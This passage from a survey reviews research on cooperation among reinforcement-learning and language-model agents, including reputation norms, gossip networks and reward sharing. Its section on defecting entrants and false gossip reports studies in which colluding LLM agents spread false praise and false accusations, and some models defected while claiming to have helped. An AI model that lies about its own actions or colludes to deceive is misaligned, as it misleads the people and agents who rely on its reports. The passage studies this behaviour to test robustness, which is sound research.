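Suppose that each agent is equally likely to gather and that a selfish gatherer keeps everything. By being selfish once, it gains an extra half unit. But there is a one-in-two chance that the exhausted partner has to gather the next night. It would bring back nothing, both agents would be exhausted, and neither would ever eat again. The gatherer would lose half a unit a night for ever, which is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) from the next night on. Sharing is therefore better when

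γ/2 × 0.5/(1 − γ) > 0.5

or when γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.9, the expected loss from being selfish is 2.25, more than four times the gain. Mazzolini and Celani compare generosity to insurance against the collapse of the community.

A selfish gatherer may be able to keep only part of the extra food. If it keeps three quarters instead of everything, it gains less by being selfish, and the threshold falls to 1/2.

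When one agent gathers much more often than the other, it can do best to be selfish while its partner does best to be generous. This happens for γ between about 0.56 and 0.83 if the frequent gatherer gathers on 90% of nights and a selfish agent keeps three quarters of the food. The frequent gatherer can take the risk because it rarely depends on its partner, who depends heavily on being fed. The arrangement doesn't last, because a quarter of a unit leaves the partner exhausted, and both agents starve the first time the partner has to gather after a selfish split.

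The supply of food also has to fall within a certain range. If half the catch is too little to keep an agent healthy, sharing can't save the partner. If food is so plentiful that even the small share keeps the partner healthy, the gatherer can be selfish without risk. When the small share is a quarter, sharing can be worthwhile only if the catch is at least one unit and less than two.

### How this differs from reciprocity

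An agent in this model only has to recognise whether its partner is healthy, not remember what its partner did. Mazzolini and Celani also point out that the recipient gains exactly as much food as the giver loses. In their terms, b equals c if only this food is counted, and threshold rules such as γ > c/b could then never be satisfied. But the gift also preserves the recipient's ability to gather, and the later benefit from that makes generosity worthwhile.

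A giver gains nothing from feeding a partner that always keeps everything. So when a selfish gatherer keeps everything, mutual selfishness is also an equilibrium in this model, even at discount factors where mutual generosity is better for both agents. Mazzolini and Celani solved the model mathematically and argued that animals could learn the generous strategy by trial and error, but they did not simulate any learners. A pair of learners that tried being selfish too early could starve before either agent discovered the value of sharing.

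### When producers learn where to go

Learning can reduce the benefit of production even when production is guaranteed. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, simulated 448 producers and 192 non-producers, whose types were fixed, on a ring of 64 patches. Producers released a resource wherever they were, and both types consumed it. Each agent used Q-learning to decide whether to stay or move to a neighbouring patch, and learned only from its own reward. That reward was higher on patches with more of the resource and lower on crowded ones.

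Producers learned to move towards richer patches. Since they also added to the resource wherever they went, their arrival made those patches richer and attracted still more producers. After 200 training episodes, the total reward of all agents was as follows:

| Who learned | Resource benefit | Crowding cost | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 2,998 | 352 | 2,199 |
| Non-producers only | 2,997 | 344 | 2,205 |
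| Producers only | 3,066 | 858 | 1,759 |
| Both, at equal learning rates | 3,001 | 576 | 1,977 |

The total also subtracts a fixed 448 for production. When only the producers learned, the total was 20% lower than when everyone moved at random. The producers found richer patches, but their average reward also fell, from 3.38 to 3.23.

Moving producers around can't add much benefit, because the total amount produced stays the same and the agents consume nearly all of it wherever they are. But the harm from crowding rises steeply as agents gather in the same places. Each agent accounts for the crowding it suffers but not the crowding it causes for others.

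Zhang and Zhao confirmed the role of resource-seeking by replacing the learned policies with simpler rules that had the same preference for richer patches. Producers still formed dense clusters, and total reward was still low. When the researchers removed the preference, the clusters disappeared and total reward returned to about its level under random movement.

They then trained agents with a toll equal to the crowding each imposed on others. The reported totals exclude the toll. When both types learned at equal rates, the toll raised the total from 1,977 to 2,203, about the same as under random movement. When only producers learned, it recovered about 63% of the loss.

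These results come from agents that had trained for a limited time and had not settled into an equilibrium. When both types learned in longer runs, the total fell further, to 1,587. At some learning rates, the producers' clusters travelled around the ring together, and with more training this movement could stop or reverse. But in every longer run without the toll, total reward stayed below the level of random movement from the twentieth episode on.

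Zhang and Zhao fixed each agent's type, so we can't tell from their study whether the producers would have kept producing if they had been free to stop. On any given patch, non-producers earned at least as much as producers, so the producers might well have learned to stop.

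## When production is repaid by third parties

An agent that helps a stranger may never meet that stranger again, but other agents that find out can help it in return. Suppose A helps B, C hears about it, and C later helps A. A has recovered what it lost, even though B has given nothing back. Biologists and economists call this indirect reciprocity.

For third parties to repay A's help, information about it has to get from those who saw it to those A will meet next. Most models condense that information into a reputation, a label such as "good" or "bad" that an agent carries from one partner to the next. A social norm is the rule that assigns an agent a label based on what it did.

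### Image scoring

Under the simplest norm, image scoring, an agent earns a good reputation by helping and a bad one by refusing. Other agents can then help partners with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones.

Geng and colleagues work out when learners will keep discriminating, using the same best-response test as for repeated partners. Random pairs from a population play the donation game. Each agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q, and otherwise treats the partner as good.

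Suppose everyone else discriminates and one agent refuses a good partner. It saves c and becomes bad. In its next encounter, the new partner sees the bad label with probability q and withholds b. If the agent helps in that encounter, it becomes good again, so its refusal has no further effect. Refusing therefore saves c now and loses γqb on average one round later. Helping is better when

γq > c/b

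With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, q must be above 0.37. If partners see reputations half the time, an agent that refuses saves 1 but loses 1.35, so it is worse off. At 30%, it loses only 0.81, so it is better off refusing. Patience can only partly make up for poor information, because even an agent with γ close to 1 needs q to be above one third.

Geng and colleagues also simulated 100 Q-learners with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. The agents started by defecting and learned to discriminate. At these settings γq is about 0.9 and c/b is only 0.2, so the simulation doesn't test the exact threshold.

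### Refusing a defector

In that simulation, the agents always refused bad partners and learned only how to treat good ones. Under image scoring, an agent's label depends only on its own last action, so an agent that helps any partner, good or bad, gives up c now and gains γqb later. If this trade is worthwhile with good partners, it is equally worthwhile with bad ones, and an agent free to choose how to treat both would learn to help everyone. Tit-for-tat fails between repeated partners for the same reason. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) point out in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that once agents that help everyone have spread, exploiters can take advantage of them.

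The flaw in image scoring is that an agent that refuses a known defector gets the same bad label as an agent that refuses an honest partner. Richer norms also take the recipient's reputation into account. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, compare several. The table gives the label that an agent earns under each:

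| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under simple standing and stern judging, an agent that refuses to help a bad partner saves c and still gets a good label, so it has an incentive to refuse. Under shunning, an agent that meets a bad partner is labelled bad whatever it does, so bad labels spread from a single mistake.

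Norms can also depend on the acting agent's own reputation. The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight norms of this kind, each paired with a matching strategy, that can maintain a high level of cooperation. These are known as the leading eight. They agree on five judgements:

- Helping a good agent is good, whether the helper was good or bad before (two judgements).
- Refusing a good agent is bad, whether the refuser was good or bad before (two judgements).
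- A good agent that refuses a bad one stays good.

The norms differ on three remaining cases: a good agent helping a bad one, a bad agent helping a bad one, and a bad agent refusing to help a bad one. Each action can count as good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Simple standing and stern judging are among them, but image scoring and shunning are not, because justified refusals count as bad under them.

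Geng and colleagues find that when agents always see reputations and rarely explore, each of the eight strategies is stable under its norm if γ > c/b. The agents in this model can learn how to treat bad partners as well as good ones. In simulations, Q-learners that began by defecting could reach any of the eight strategies.

### Learning what a label means

Earlier experiments had produced much less cooperation than those simulations, which suggest that a good norm is enough. In 2021, Anastassacos, García and colleagues imposed stern judging on ten Q-learners in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*. The agents met at random 200 times per episode for 10,000 episodes. With b = 5 and c = 1, they cooperated hardly more than under a norm that labelled everyone bad. With b = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. Models in which agents copy successful neighbours had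 predicted 70% or more at b = 5.

With γ at 0.99 and c/b at 0.2, the agents were patient enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but they mostly failed to reach it. At the start of learning, no agent's behaviour depends on the labels, so a good label brings its owner nothing and helping is a pure loss. Agents can therefore learn to defect before anyone rewards a good reputation.

The agents also had to learn what the labels meant, because a Q-learner receives "good" and "bad" only as 1 and 0. Under stern judging, an agent that helps only partners labelled 1 is always labelled 1 itself, and one that helps only partners labelled 0 is always labelled 0. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but if both are in use, the two groups refuse to help each other.

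Anastassacos and colleagues saw this happen when they gave agents an extra reward based on how well their own rule would do against itself. Most agents then learned to respond to labels, but they sometimes split between the two rules, and cooperation rose no higher than 75%.

### Seeding a few reciprocators

Adding a few agents that never learned was a more effective remedy. These agents helped partners labelled 1 and refused partners labelled 0. Unconditional cooperators would have helped everyone, giving the learners no reason to earn a good label.

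With b = 5, cooperation rose abruptly once 20% of the agents were fixed reciprocators, and the learners adopted the same rule. A short calculation suggests why 20% was enough. With two reciprocators among ten agents, a learner meets one in 2/9 of its encounters. Even if no other agent responds to labels, a good label is worth 0.99 × 5 × 2/9 = 1.10 in the next encounter, which is more than the cost of 1. With only one reciprocator, it is worth 0.55. The condition is again γq > c/b, where q is now the share of partners that respond to the label. Anastassacos and colleagues found that populations of other sizes needed about the same proportion, as this calculation would predict.

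Seeding was much less effective when the agents also had to assign the labels. A randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter and received no reward for judging well, so giving useful labels also meant producing something for others without direct benefit. On their own, the learners settled into defection. Even when half the population were fixed reciprocators, the learners cooperated only about 30% of the time. Adding the self-play reward raised this to 80%, and most of the agents then converged on image scoring.

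Smit and Santos had more success without any fixed agents. They simulated 50 Q-learners, split into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5, with b = 10 and c = 1. Under an imposed norm of stern judging, the agents learned to cooperate at a high rate, and both groups benefited. When agents used stern judging within their own group and image scoring towards the other, only the majority ended up receiving the benefits in some populations.

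These learners may have had an easier task. When an agent received help, the learning rule credited the reward directly to an action the agent had taken earlier as a donor. This built in the connection between giving and receiving, which an ordinary Q-learner has to discover. The exploration rates and population sizes also differed from those used in 2021, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the learning rule.

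### What agents must know

All of these models provide reputations in some form. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask what information agents need for cooperation to be an equilibrium. In their game, one agent in each pair is the donor and the other is the recipient. Each agent then switches roles and moves on to a new partner, and no pair meets twice. Their results concern subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing its behaviour at any point in the game, including points the agents would never normally reach.

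| Length of the game | Who learns what a donor did | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Everyone | No |
| No last round | Only the recipient | No |
| No last round | Everyone | Yes, if γ ≥ c/b |
| No last round | The recipient, who tells everyone | Yes, if γ ≥ c/b |

A known last round rules out cooperation. The final donor will refuse because a good reputation can no longer benefit it. Knowing that, the donor in the round before has nothing to gain from a good reputation either and also refuses. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

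If only the recipient sees the action, nobody the donor meets later can respond to it, so the donor saves c by refusing and loses nothing. The proof assumes that agents respond only to public information. In practice, a recipient that was refused might start refusing others, and the refusals could eventually spread back to the first defector.

With a public record, agents can help as long as nobody has ever defected. An agent that alternates between giving and receiving then gets −c, b, −c and so on, which is worth

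(γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

in total. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is about 8.9, compared with 0 for an agent that refuses and brings cooperation to an end.

Gossip can replace the public record if recipients tell the truth. But a recipient's payoff doesn't depend on what it reports, so truthful gossip is itself a resource produced for others without direct benefit. An agent that learned only from reward could therefore drift into reporting nonsense.

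The strategy in the gossip proof has the same flaw as image scoring. Donors refuse anyone reported as a defector, but recipients report only whether the donor helped. A donor that refuses a known defector would therefore be reported as a defector itself, and would do better to help. The proof doesn't cover this case. To avoid the problem, agents would have to excuse justified refusals, as the leading eight do.

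Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these conditions, because if every donor ignores what others say, nobody gains by earning a good reputation. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether agents use the information.

### Strategies handed down between generations

In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models could develop indirect reciprocity over several generations. Twelve agents each started with 10 units and wrote down a strategy, then played 12 rounds with changing partners. A donor could give any amount of its units, and the recipient received twice as much. Before choosing, the donor saw what share the recipient had given when it last donated, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

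After each game, the half of the agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations. Every agent used the same model, which never changed, so all the learning took place in the written strategies.

Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became clearly more cooperative over the generations. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and donations by OpenAI's GPT-4o declined. Claude became more cooperative in only three of its five runs. Those three had the highest average donations in the first generation, at 50%, 53% and 54% of a donor's resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there is a threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to locate it. Such a threshold would mean that cooperation has a basin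 of attraction here too.

Showing donors a longer history seems to have helped. When donors saw only the recipient's own last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and Gemini's small gains disappeared. From that alone, a donor can't tell whether a recipient refused an honest partner or a defector. Letting agents spend resources to punish others helped Claude somewhat but hurt Gemini, whose agents punished in 14% of encounters.

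Zhu and colleagues object that the game had a finite length, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. This is true when everyone knows which round is last, but Vallinder and Hughes did not tell the agents how many rounds there would be. The agents knew the game would end, but couldn't reason backwards from a known final round. An agent that thinks another round is likely is in much the same position as one with a high discount factor, so cooperating could be sensible given what the agents knew.

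The survival rule is a bigger obstacle to cooperation, because an agent had to end up richer than its rivals and every gift made a rival richer. Generous agents could survive only if others gave more to them than to stingy ones. In six generations of Claude's best run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with only two generations of GPT-4o's best run. The Claude agents thus appear to have rewarded generosity at least some of the time, which is better evidence of indirect reciprocity than a rise in donations alone.

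### Gossip between language models

Vallinder and Hughes gave every donor an accurate record, while Zhu and colleagues let the agents inform each other, in a system called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network). After each donation decision, the recipient writes a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Donors can read all earlier messages and their own memories. Zhu and colleagues describe each agent in its instructions as rational, far-sighted and interested only in its own payoff, and do not tell it to cooperate or track reputations.

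Nine agents played 36 rounds with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, and each made about four decisions as a donor. In some games the instructions gave the number of rounds, and in others they described the game as endless. Zhu and colleagues ran each condition five times per model. The percentages of donors that helped were these:

| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
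| *Chat models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model when the game had no stated end. The size of the effect is uncertain for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen, whose results varied widely between runs. Gossip also raised the agents' earnings in an investment game and a simulated market.

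The agents had an advantage over the Q-learners of 2021 because they could already interpret praise and criticism. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with an unexplained 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply. Telling the agents that 1 was positive and 0 negative helped, but several models still cooperated less than with full messages. Language therefore seems to solve much of the problem of agreeing on labels.

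### Do reasoning models follow incentives?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them and defect otherwise, while chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them. The claim about reasoning models fits the table well. All four defected without gossip and almost always defected when the game had a known end.

The second half depends mostly on two models. GPT-4o mini helped in nearly every round with gossip, whether or not the game had a known end, and Llama 4 Maverick helped in about half the rounds when the end was known. The other two chat models behaved much like the reasoning models.

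DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the fairest comparison, because Zhu and colleagues ran it both with and without its thinking mode. The results were almost identical, at 0, 100 and 0% with thinking and 0, 94 and 0% without. The grouping is also questionable, because Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct are instruction-tuned models, which developers usually distinguish from reasoning models. Individual models clearly differ, but the evidence that reasoning causes the differences is weak.

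The games described as endless also stopped after 36 rounds, so only the instructions distinguished them from games with a known end. A model might recognise "infinite-horizon" from textbooks and give the textbook answer without working out what it stood to gain. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because cooperation generally rose with the discount factor when Zhu and colleagues varied it in the instructions, especially among reasoning models. In a note on its decision, one DeepSeek agent weighed saving 1 by refusing against losing later payments of 5 because of a bad reputation.

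A Gemini agent that defected wrote that its action could have no later consequences, apparently overlooking the gossip. Mistakes can also lead to too much giving. Since the instructions told every agent to maximise its own payoff, a model that gave when giving didn't raise its payoff may have misjudged the game or acted out of a habit of being helpful. Such a habit can help others, but it doesn't make the behaviour an equilibrium.

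Cooperation also depended on the form of the game. In a version where both agents chose at the same time, with five agents and ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time with gossip, compared with 94% in the original game. GPT-4o mini cooperated 91% of the time without gossip. We should therefore be cautious about treating a single cooperation rate as a fixed trait of a model.

### Defecting entrants and false gossip

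Zhu and colleagues tested whether ALIGN groups could protect themselves by adding an agent that always defected and never gossiped. The others helped it less as it refused more partners and their complaints accumulated. Reasoning models criticised it more harshly than chat models did, which could make their warnings easier to act on. The defector still gained at first, because a newcomer with no history looks no worse than an honest agent.

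Zhu and colleagues then added two colluding agents that always defected, falsely praised each other and accused honest agents of defecting. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the two colluders. They attribute this to agents comparing the gossip with their own experience. For example, an agent that has helped someone and then reads a message claiming it refused can infer that the message's author is unreliable.

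This attack may have been fairly mild. In the standard schedule, each pair meets only once, and only the recipient reports. If the test followed that schedule, only one attacker could praise the other, and only once, while honest recipients had several chances to report the attackers' defections. A larger group of attackers, or one that could post without limit, would be harder to resist.

In a further test, donors could also describe their own actions, so they could lie about what they had done. Most models still cooperated. The stronger reasoning models were mostly honest, but some weaker models defected and claimed to have helped, which lowered their own earnings in the long run. These agents followed instructions and read a shared record, and they weren't trained further between games. The tests therefore don't show whether honest gossip would survive among agents that kept learning from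 their own rewards.

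## Agents whose own motives include others

In the gossip games, a donor could expect somebody to repay it later. An agent whose own reward rises when others do well can produce resources for them even if nobody will ever repay it.

An agent's material payoff is what the game gives it, such as apples, money or energy. Its learning reward is the number it learns to increase. The two were mostly the same in the earlier games, but a designer can add a term for other agents' payoffs to the learning reward without changing the material payoff. Researchers call such a term an intrinsic motivation, as Hughes and colleagues explain in their study of reputation.

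Whether the agent then produces "without individual benefit" depends on whether benefit means material payoff or learning reward. In material payoff, its gifts are costly production, because the agent ends up with less. In learning reward, they are by-product production, because giving raises the reward at once, which is why the agent keeps giving. Both descriptions are correct.

An agent's behaviour alone may not reveal its motive. An agent that cleans a river might get reward when other agents get apples, or from the act of cleaning. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that by placing agents in different groups, they could reliably separate an agent's own rewards from the weight it gives to others' welfare.

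### How much weight others need

Suppose an agent in the donation game adds w times its partner's payoff to its own. Producing lowers its own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, so its learning reward changes by

wb − c

The agent therefore produces when w is above c/b, which is 1/3 for b = 3 and c = 1. At w = 0.5 its learning rewards are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
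| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5 | 0 |

For an agent with such motives, cooperating is better than defecting by 0.5, whatever its partner does. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium between two such agents, and policy-gradient learners move towards it as long as they sometimes produce at the start. The material payoffs are the same as in the original game, so a cooperator that meets a defector still loses 1.

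Agents can also swap shares of their rewards. If each keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to its partner, producing changes the producer's reward by (1 − s)b − sc. This is positive when

s < b/(b + c)

or 3/4 in the example. At exactly 3/4, the agent gives its partner's payoff one third as much weight as its own, so the two thresholds express the same condition. In the public goods game the limit is r/k. Five participants with r = 3 will contribute if each keeps less than 60% of its reward.

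A swap of rewards can be a real payment or only a change in an agent's motives. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits. A nation that spared the fish would then be repaid with money from its neighbours' larger catches. If a designer only adds a partner's apples to the producer's reward in training, the producer's motive changes, but it never receives the apples.

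### The self-interest level

The rules of a world such as Clean Up don't give values for b and c, so Willis and colleagues estimated the threshold by training agents. They define the self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while every agent still prefers to cooperate. A lower level means a harder dilemma. For the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the level is 3/4.

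Their method has three steps:

1. Train one agent alone, then add players one at a time. Each learns from its own reward, so the full group has a chance to settle into selfish behaviour.
2. Continue training while lowering, in stages, the share that each agent keeps.
3. Find the largest share at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total at any share.

Willis and colleagues applied this to groups of seven in two worlds. In Commons Harvest, apples regrow more slowly as a patch empties and never regrow once it is bare. Total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33% of their own reward and 540 when they kept 29%, so the self-interest level lies between those shares. In Clean Up, it lies between 25% and 29%.

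These levels are far lower than 75% largely because an agent divides what it gives away among six others. In a seven-player version of the donation game, where each gift still goes to one agent, the limit with b = 3 and c = 1 would be 33%. At 29%, an agent's own reward counts 2.5 times as much as each other agent's, and at 25% it counts twice as much. By this measure, both worlds are slightly harder than the running example.

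The figure for Clean Up is less certain than the one for Commons Harvest. Groups that kept 29% earned 4,173 on average and groups that kept 25% earned 4,613, but Willis and colleagues ran only five groups, and the difference had a p-value of 0.06. That was significant at their cut-off of 0.1, but at the more common 0.05, Clean Up would fall in the same range as Commons Harvest.

Sharing rewards changed who did the work. Before sharing, three agents in one Clean Up group cleaned the river at the start of the game, left to pick apples as soon as some grew, and returned only when the apples ran out. After sharing began, one of the three cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got all its reward from the others' shares.

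When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only ever played alone, the groups learned to cooperate even when each agent kept slightly more of its reward than the self-interest level, though learning took longer. The level describes how much sharing a group needs to unlearn selfish habits, so it depends on basins of attraction as well as incentives.

The third environment, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, though it looked like one. Agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. Agents did not learn this unless they had first practised in smaller groups, where each gets a larger part of a green mushroom's reward. Because the problem was poor learning, giving agents a concern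 for others by sharing rewards did not help the group.

### Exploited or outcompeted

Caring about others can keep an agent producing for them, but it can also leave the agent open to exploitation. Suppose an agent that gives the other's payoff a weight of w = 0.5 plays against an unconditional defector. In every round, the caring agent loses 1 and the defector gains 3. The caring agent's learning reward is still 0.5 higher than if it had withheld, so further learning won't lead it to stop.

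Selection among agents depends on material payoff. When pairs form at random in a large population, caring and selfish agents receive gifts equally often, but only the caring agents give, so their payoff is 1 lower per round. If agents with higher payoffs leave more copies, the caring motive dies out.

The usual reply is that pairs don't always form at random. Relatives often live near one another, and members of a group may share a motive. Let m be the probability that an agent meets its own type for certain, and suppose that otherwise it meets a random member of the population. The average caring agent then earns

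mb − c

more than the average selfish one. The motive spreads when m is above c/b, which is again 1/3. This is Hamilton's rule, with m in the place of relatedness.

An agent thus produces only if w is above 1/3, and its motive survives selection only if m is above 1/3. The two conditions are independent. In a population with w = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the caring agents all produce, but they earn 0.7 less per round than the selfish ones, so they become rarer. If a designer fixes the motive and there is no selection, m doesn't matter.

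### Aversion to inequality

In the 2018 experiments by Hughes and colleagues, the designers gave agents an aversion to unequal rewards. For two agents, the learning reward is

own payoff − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

In larger groups, the agent averages these amounts over the others. Hughes and colleagues compare α to envy and β to guilt.

Unlike a fixed weight on others' payoffs, an aversion to unequal payoffs can make an agent's choice depend on what its partner does. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves its partner with −1. If each point of its lead reduces its learning reward by β, that reward is 3 − 4β, compared with 2 for cooperating, so it cooperates with a cooperator if β is above 1/4. Against a defector, cooperating would lower its payoff by 1 and put it behind its partner, so it always defects.

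Inequity aversion therefore turns the donation game into a stag hunt, in which guilt makes cooperation possible but envy makes it harder to reach. With guilt at β = 0.5 and no envy, an agent should cooperate if its partner does so more than half the time. Adding envy at α = 5 raises that threshold to about 95%, because the agent strongly dislikes giving and getting nothing back.

Agents in Clean Up earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues had them compare running totals that fade gradually. An agent is penalized at every step until its lead fades, so even a small β can have a large effect. If the totals fade by 2.5% per step and β is 0.05, an agent that moves one apple ahead of everyone and stays ahead as the lead fades eventually loses 2 in penalties, twice what the apple was worth.

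Guilt increased cooperation in Clean Up much more than envy did. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Envious agents cooperated no more than selfish ones, probably because envy gives an agent a reason to fine free-riders but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, a game similar to Commons Harvest, a single envious agent among five could protect the apples by fining agents that took too many, though the group lost a great deal to fines.

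When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty, its benefit disappeared. Without the delay, an agent is penalized for being ahead of others well before its cleaning would produce apples, so some of the improvement came from earlier feedback making learning easier.

Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because cooperation in Clean Up succeeded only when most of the group was guilty. In the donation game, a guilty agent can refuse to donate to a defector, but a cleaner can't keep a free-rider away from the apples.

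Later work changed the formula. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which dates from 2022, combines concern for others with concern for equality:

u = [α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ sets how much inequality matters. At ρ = 1 the formula is the same as swapping rewards, so with α = 1/2 an agent values returns of 3 and 1 at 2, the same as returns of 2 and 2. At ρ = −1 it values 3 and 1 at only 1.5. Agents with this motive earned more in total than inequity-averse agents and shared it more equally. Concern for others led them to contribute, and their contributions were mutual because they also cared about equality. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) addresses a remaining problem, which is that comparing raw rewards can be misleading when agents have unequal opportunities.

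### Seeing a need and feeling it

An agent might know that another is in need and still have no reason to help. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested this with agents whose only aim was to keep their energy near a target. An agent received reward whenever its energy moved closer to the target.

In their first experiment, one agent, the Possessor, had food, and at each step it could eat or pass food to a partner that had none. The partner couldn't act at all, so it could never repay a gift. The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor:

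| Possessor's reward depends on | Cannot see partner's energy | Can see partner's energy |
|---|---|---|
| **Its own energy only** | rarely passed food | rarely passed food |
| **Its own energy and half the partner's gap** | passed food often | passed food mainly when needed |

Seeing the partner's hunger made no difference by itself, because the Possessor still had no reason to give. Once the partner's energy affected the Possessor's reward, the same observation became useful, because the Possessor could wait to give until the partner was hungry.

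The Possessor lost little by passing food in this setting, since an agent with high energy has little use for another meal. Yoshida and Man also built a world where the Possessor had to carry food to a trapped partner, and another where both agents moved around and became immobile when their energy ran low. Helping took more effort in these worlds, and again it appeared only when the agents' states were coupled. The experiments included no selfish competitors, so they didn't test whether coupled agents could compete successfully against them.

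In these experiments, and in those on inequity aversion, each agent had direct access to other agents' rewards or internal states, which real agents seldom have. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, have each agent estimate others' rewards instead. The agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate another agent's reward from what it sees that agent do. If it has learned that eating an apple brings a reward of 1, it will estimate that another agent eating an apple also receives 1.

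The experiments used Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Escape Room. In Escape Room, some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave. In Clean Up and Escape Room, the best agents using estimated rewards did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. Inequity-averse agents in Clean Up produced more with estimates than with true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, true rewards led to higher total output, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

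The method works best when all agents get reward from the same things, because each agent estimates another's reward as what it would have received in the other's place. If their rewards differ, it may help in ways the other doesn't value. The method also doesn't determine which agent gives up reward to help the others, and Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost no reward. In Escape Room, giving the agents a lasting record of who had been ahead in earlier games led them to take turns at the lever.

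### Helping without knowing the goal

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) rewarded a helper agent for widening the choices of another agent, the leader. The idea is that more options are useful for most goals, so the helper can assist without knowing the leader's goal or estimating its reward.

One measure of choice is the number of places the leader can reach within a given number of steps. A simpler one is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the leader's next move. A leader equally likely to make any of four moves has twice the entropy of one equally likely to make either of two.

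In one test, only the helper could open a door between the leader and an apple. A helper that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch that kept the door open. In a foraging game that required two agents to reach each apple together, the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because their measure gave more frequent feedback than the leader's reward, which changed only when a pursuer caught the leader.

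The leader does not always need more choice. In another test, the leader's apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, where the leader had few possible moves. Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance to keep the leader out, while helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of its way.

These helpers had no reward of their own to give up, apart from a small penalty for leaving the area in the game of tag. The results are therefore evidence about how to direct help, but they don't show how strong the motive would have to be for an agent to help when doing so reduces its own reward. In the foraging and tag games, the researchers also calculated the helper's reward directly from the leader's policy, which a helper outside the laboratory could not see.

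### Training with uncertain loyalties

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, varied during training whose rewards each agent shared. He argued against simply training agents to be prosocial, because they would never meet a defector during training, so nobody could say how they would respond to one.

At the start of every game, the program randomly chose the groups and how strongly members of a group shared rewards. Each agent saw only a noisy version of these relationships, noisier for some agents than for others. An agent that didn't know whether its partner was a friend had to judge by the partner's behaviour. Baker then tested the agents with no sharing and no uncertainty, so that each agent's reward was only its own payoff.

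The main test was a repeated donation game with b = 4 and c = 2 and a 10% chance of ending after each round. At those payoffs, an agent has an immediate reason to produce if it gives its partner's payoff more than half the weight of its own. Under Baker's sampling rules, an agent does so in about three out of eight training games. Agents therefore met some partners that were inclined to cooperate and some that were not, which made it useful to tell them apart.

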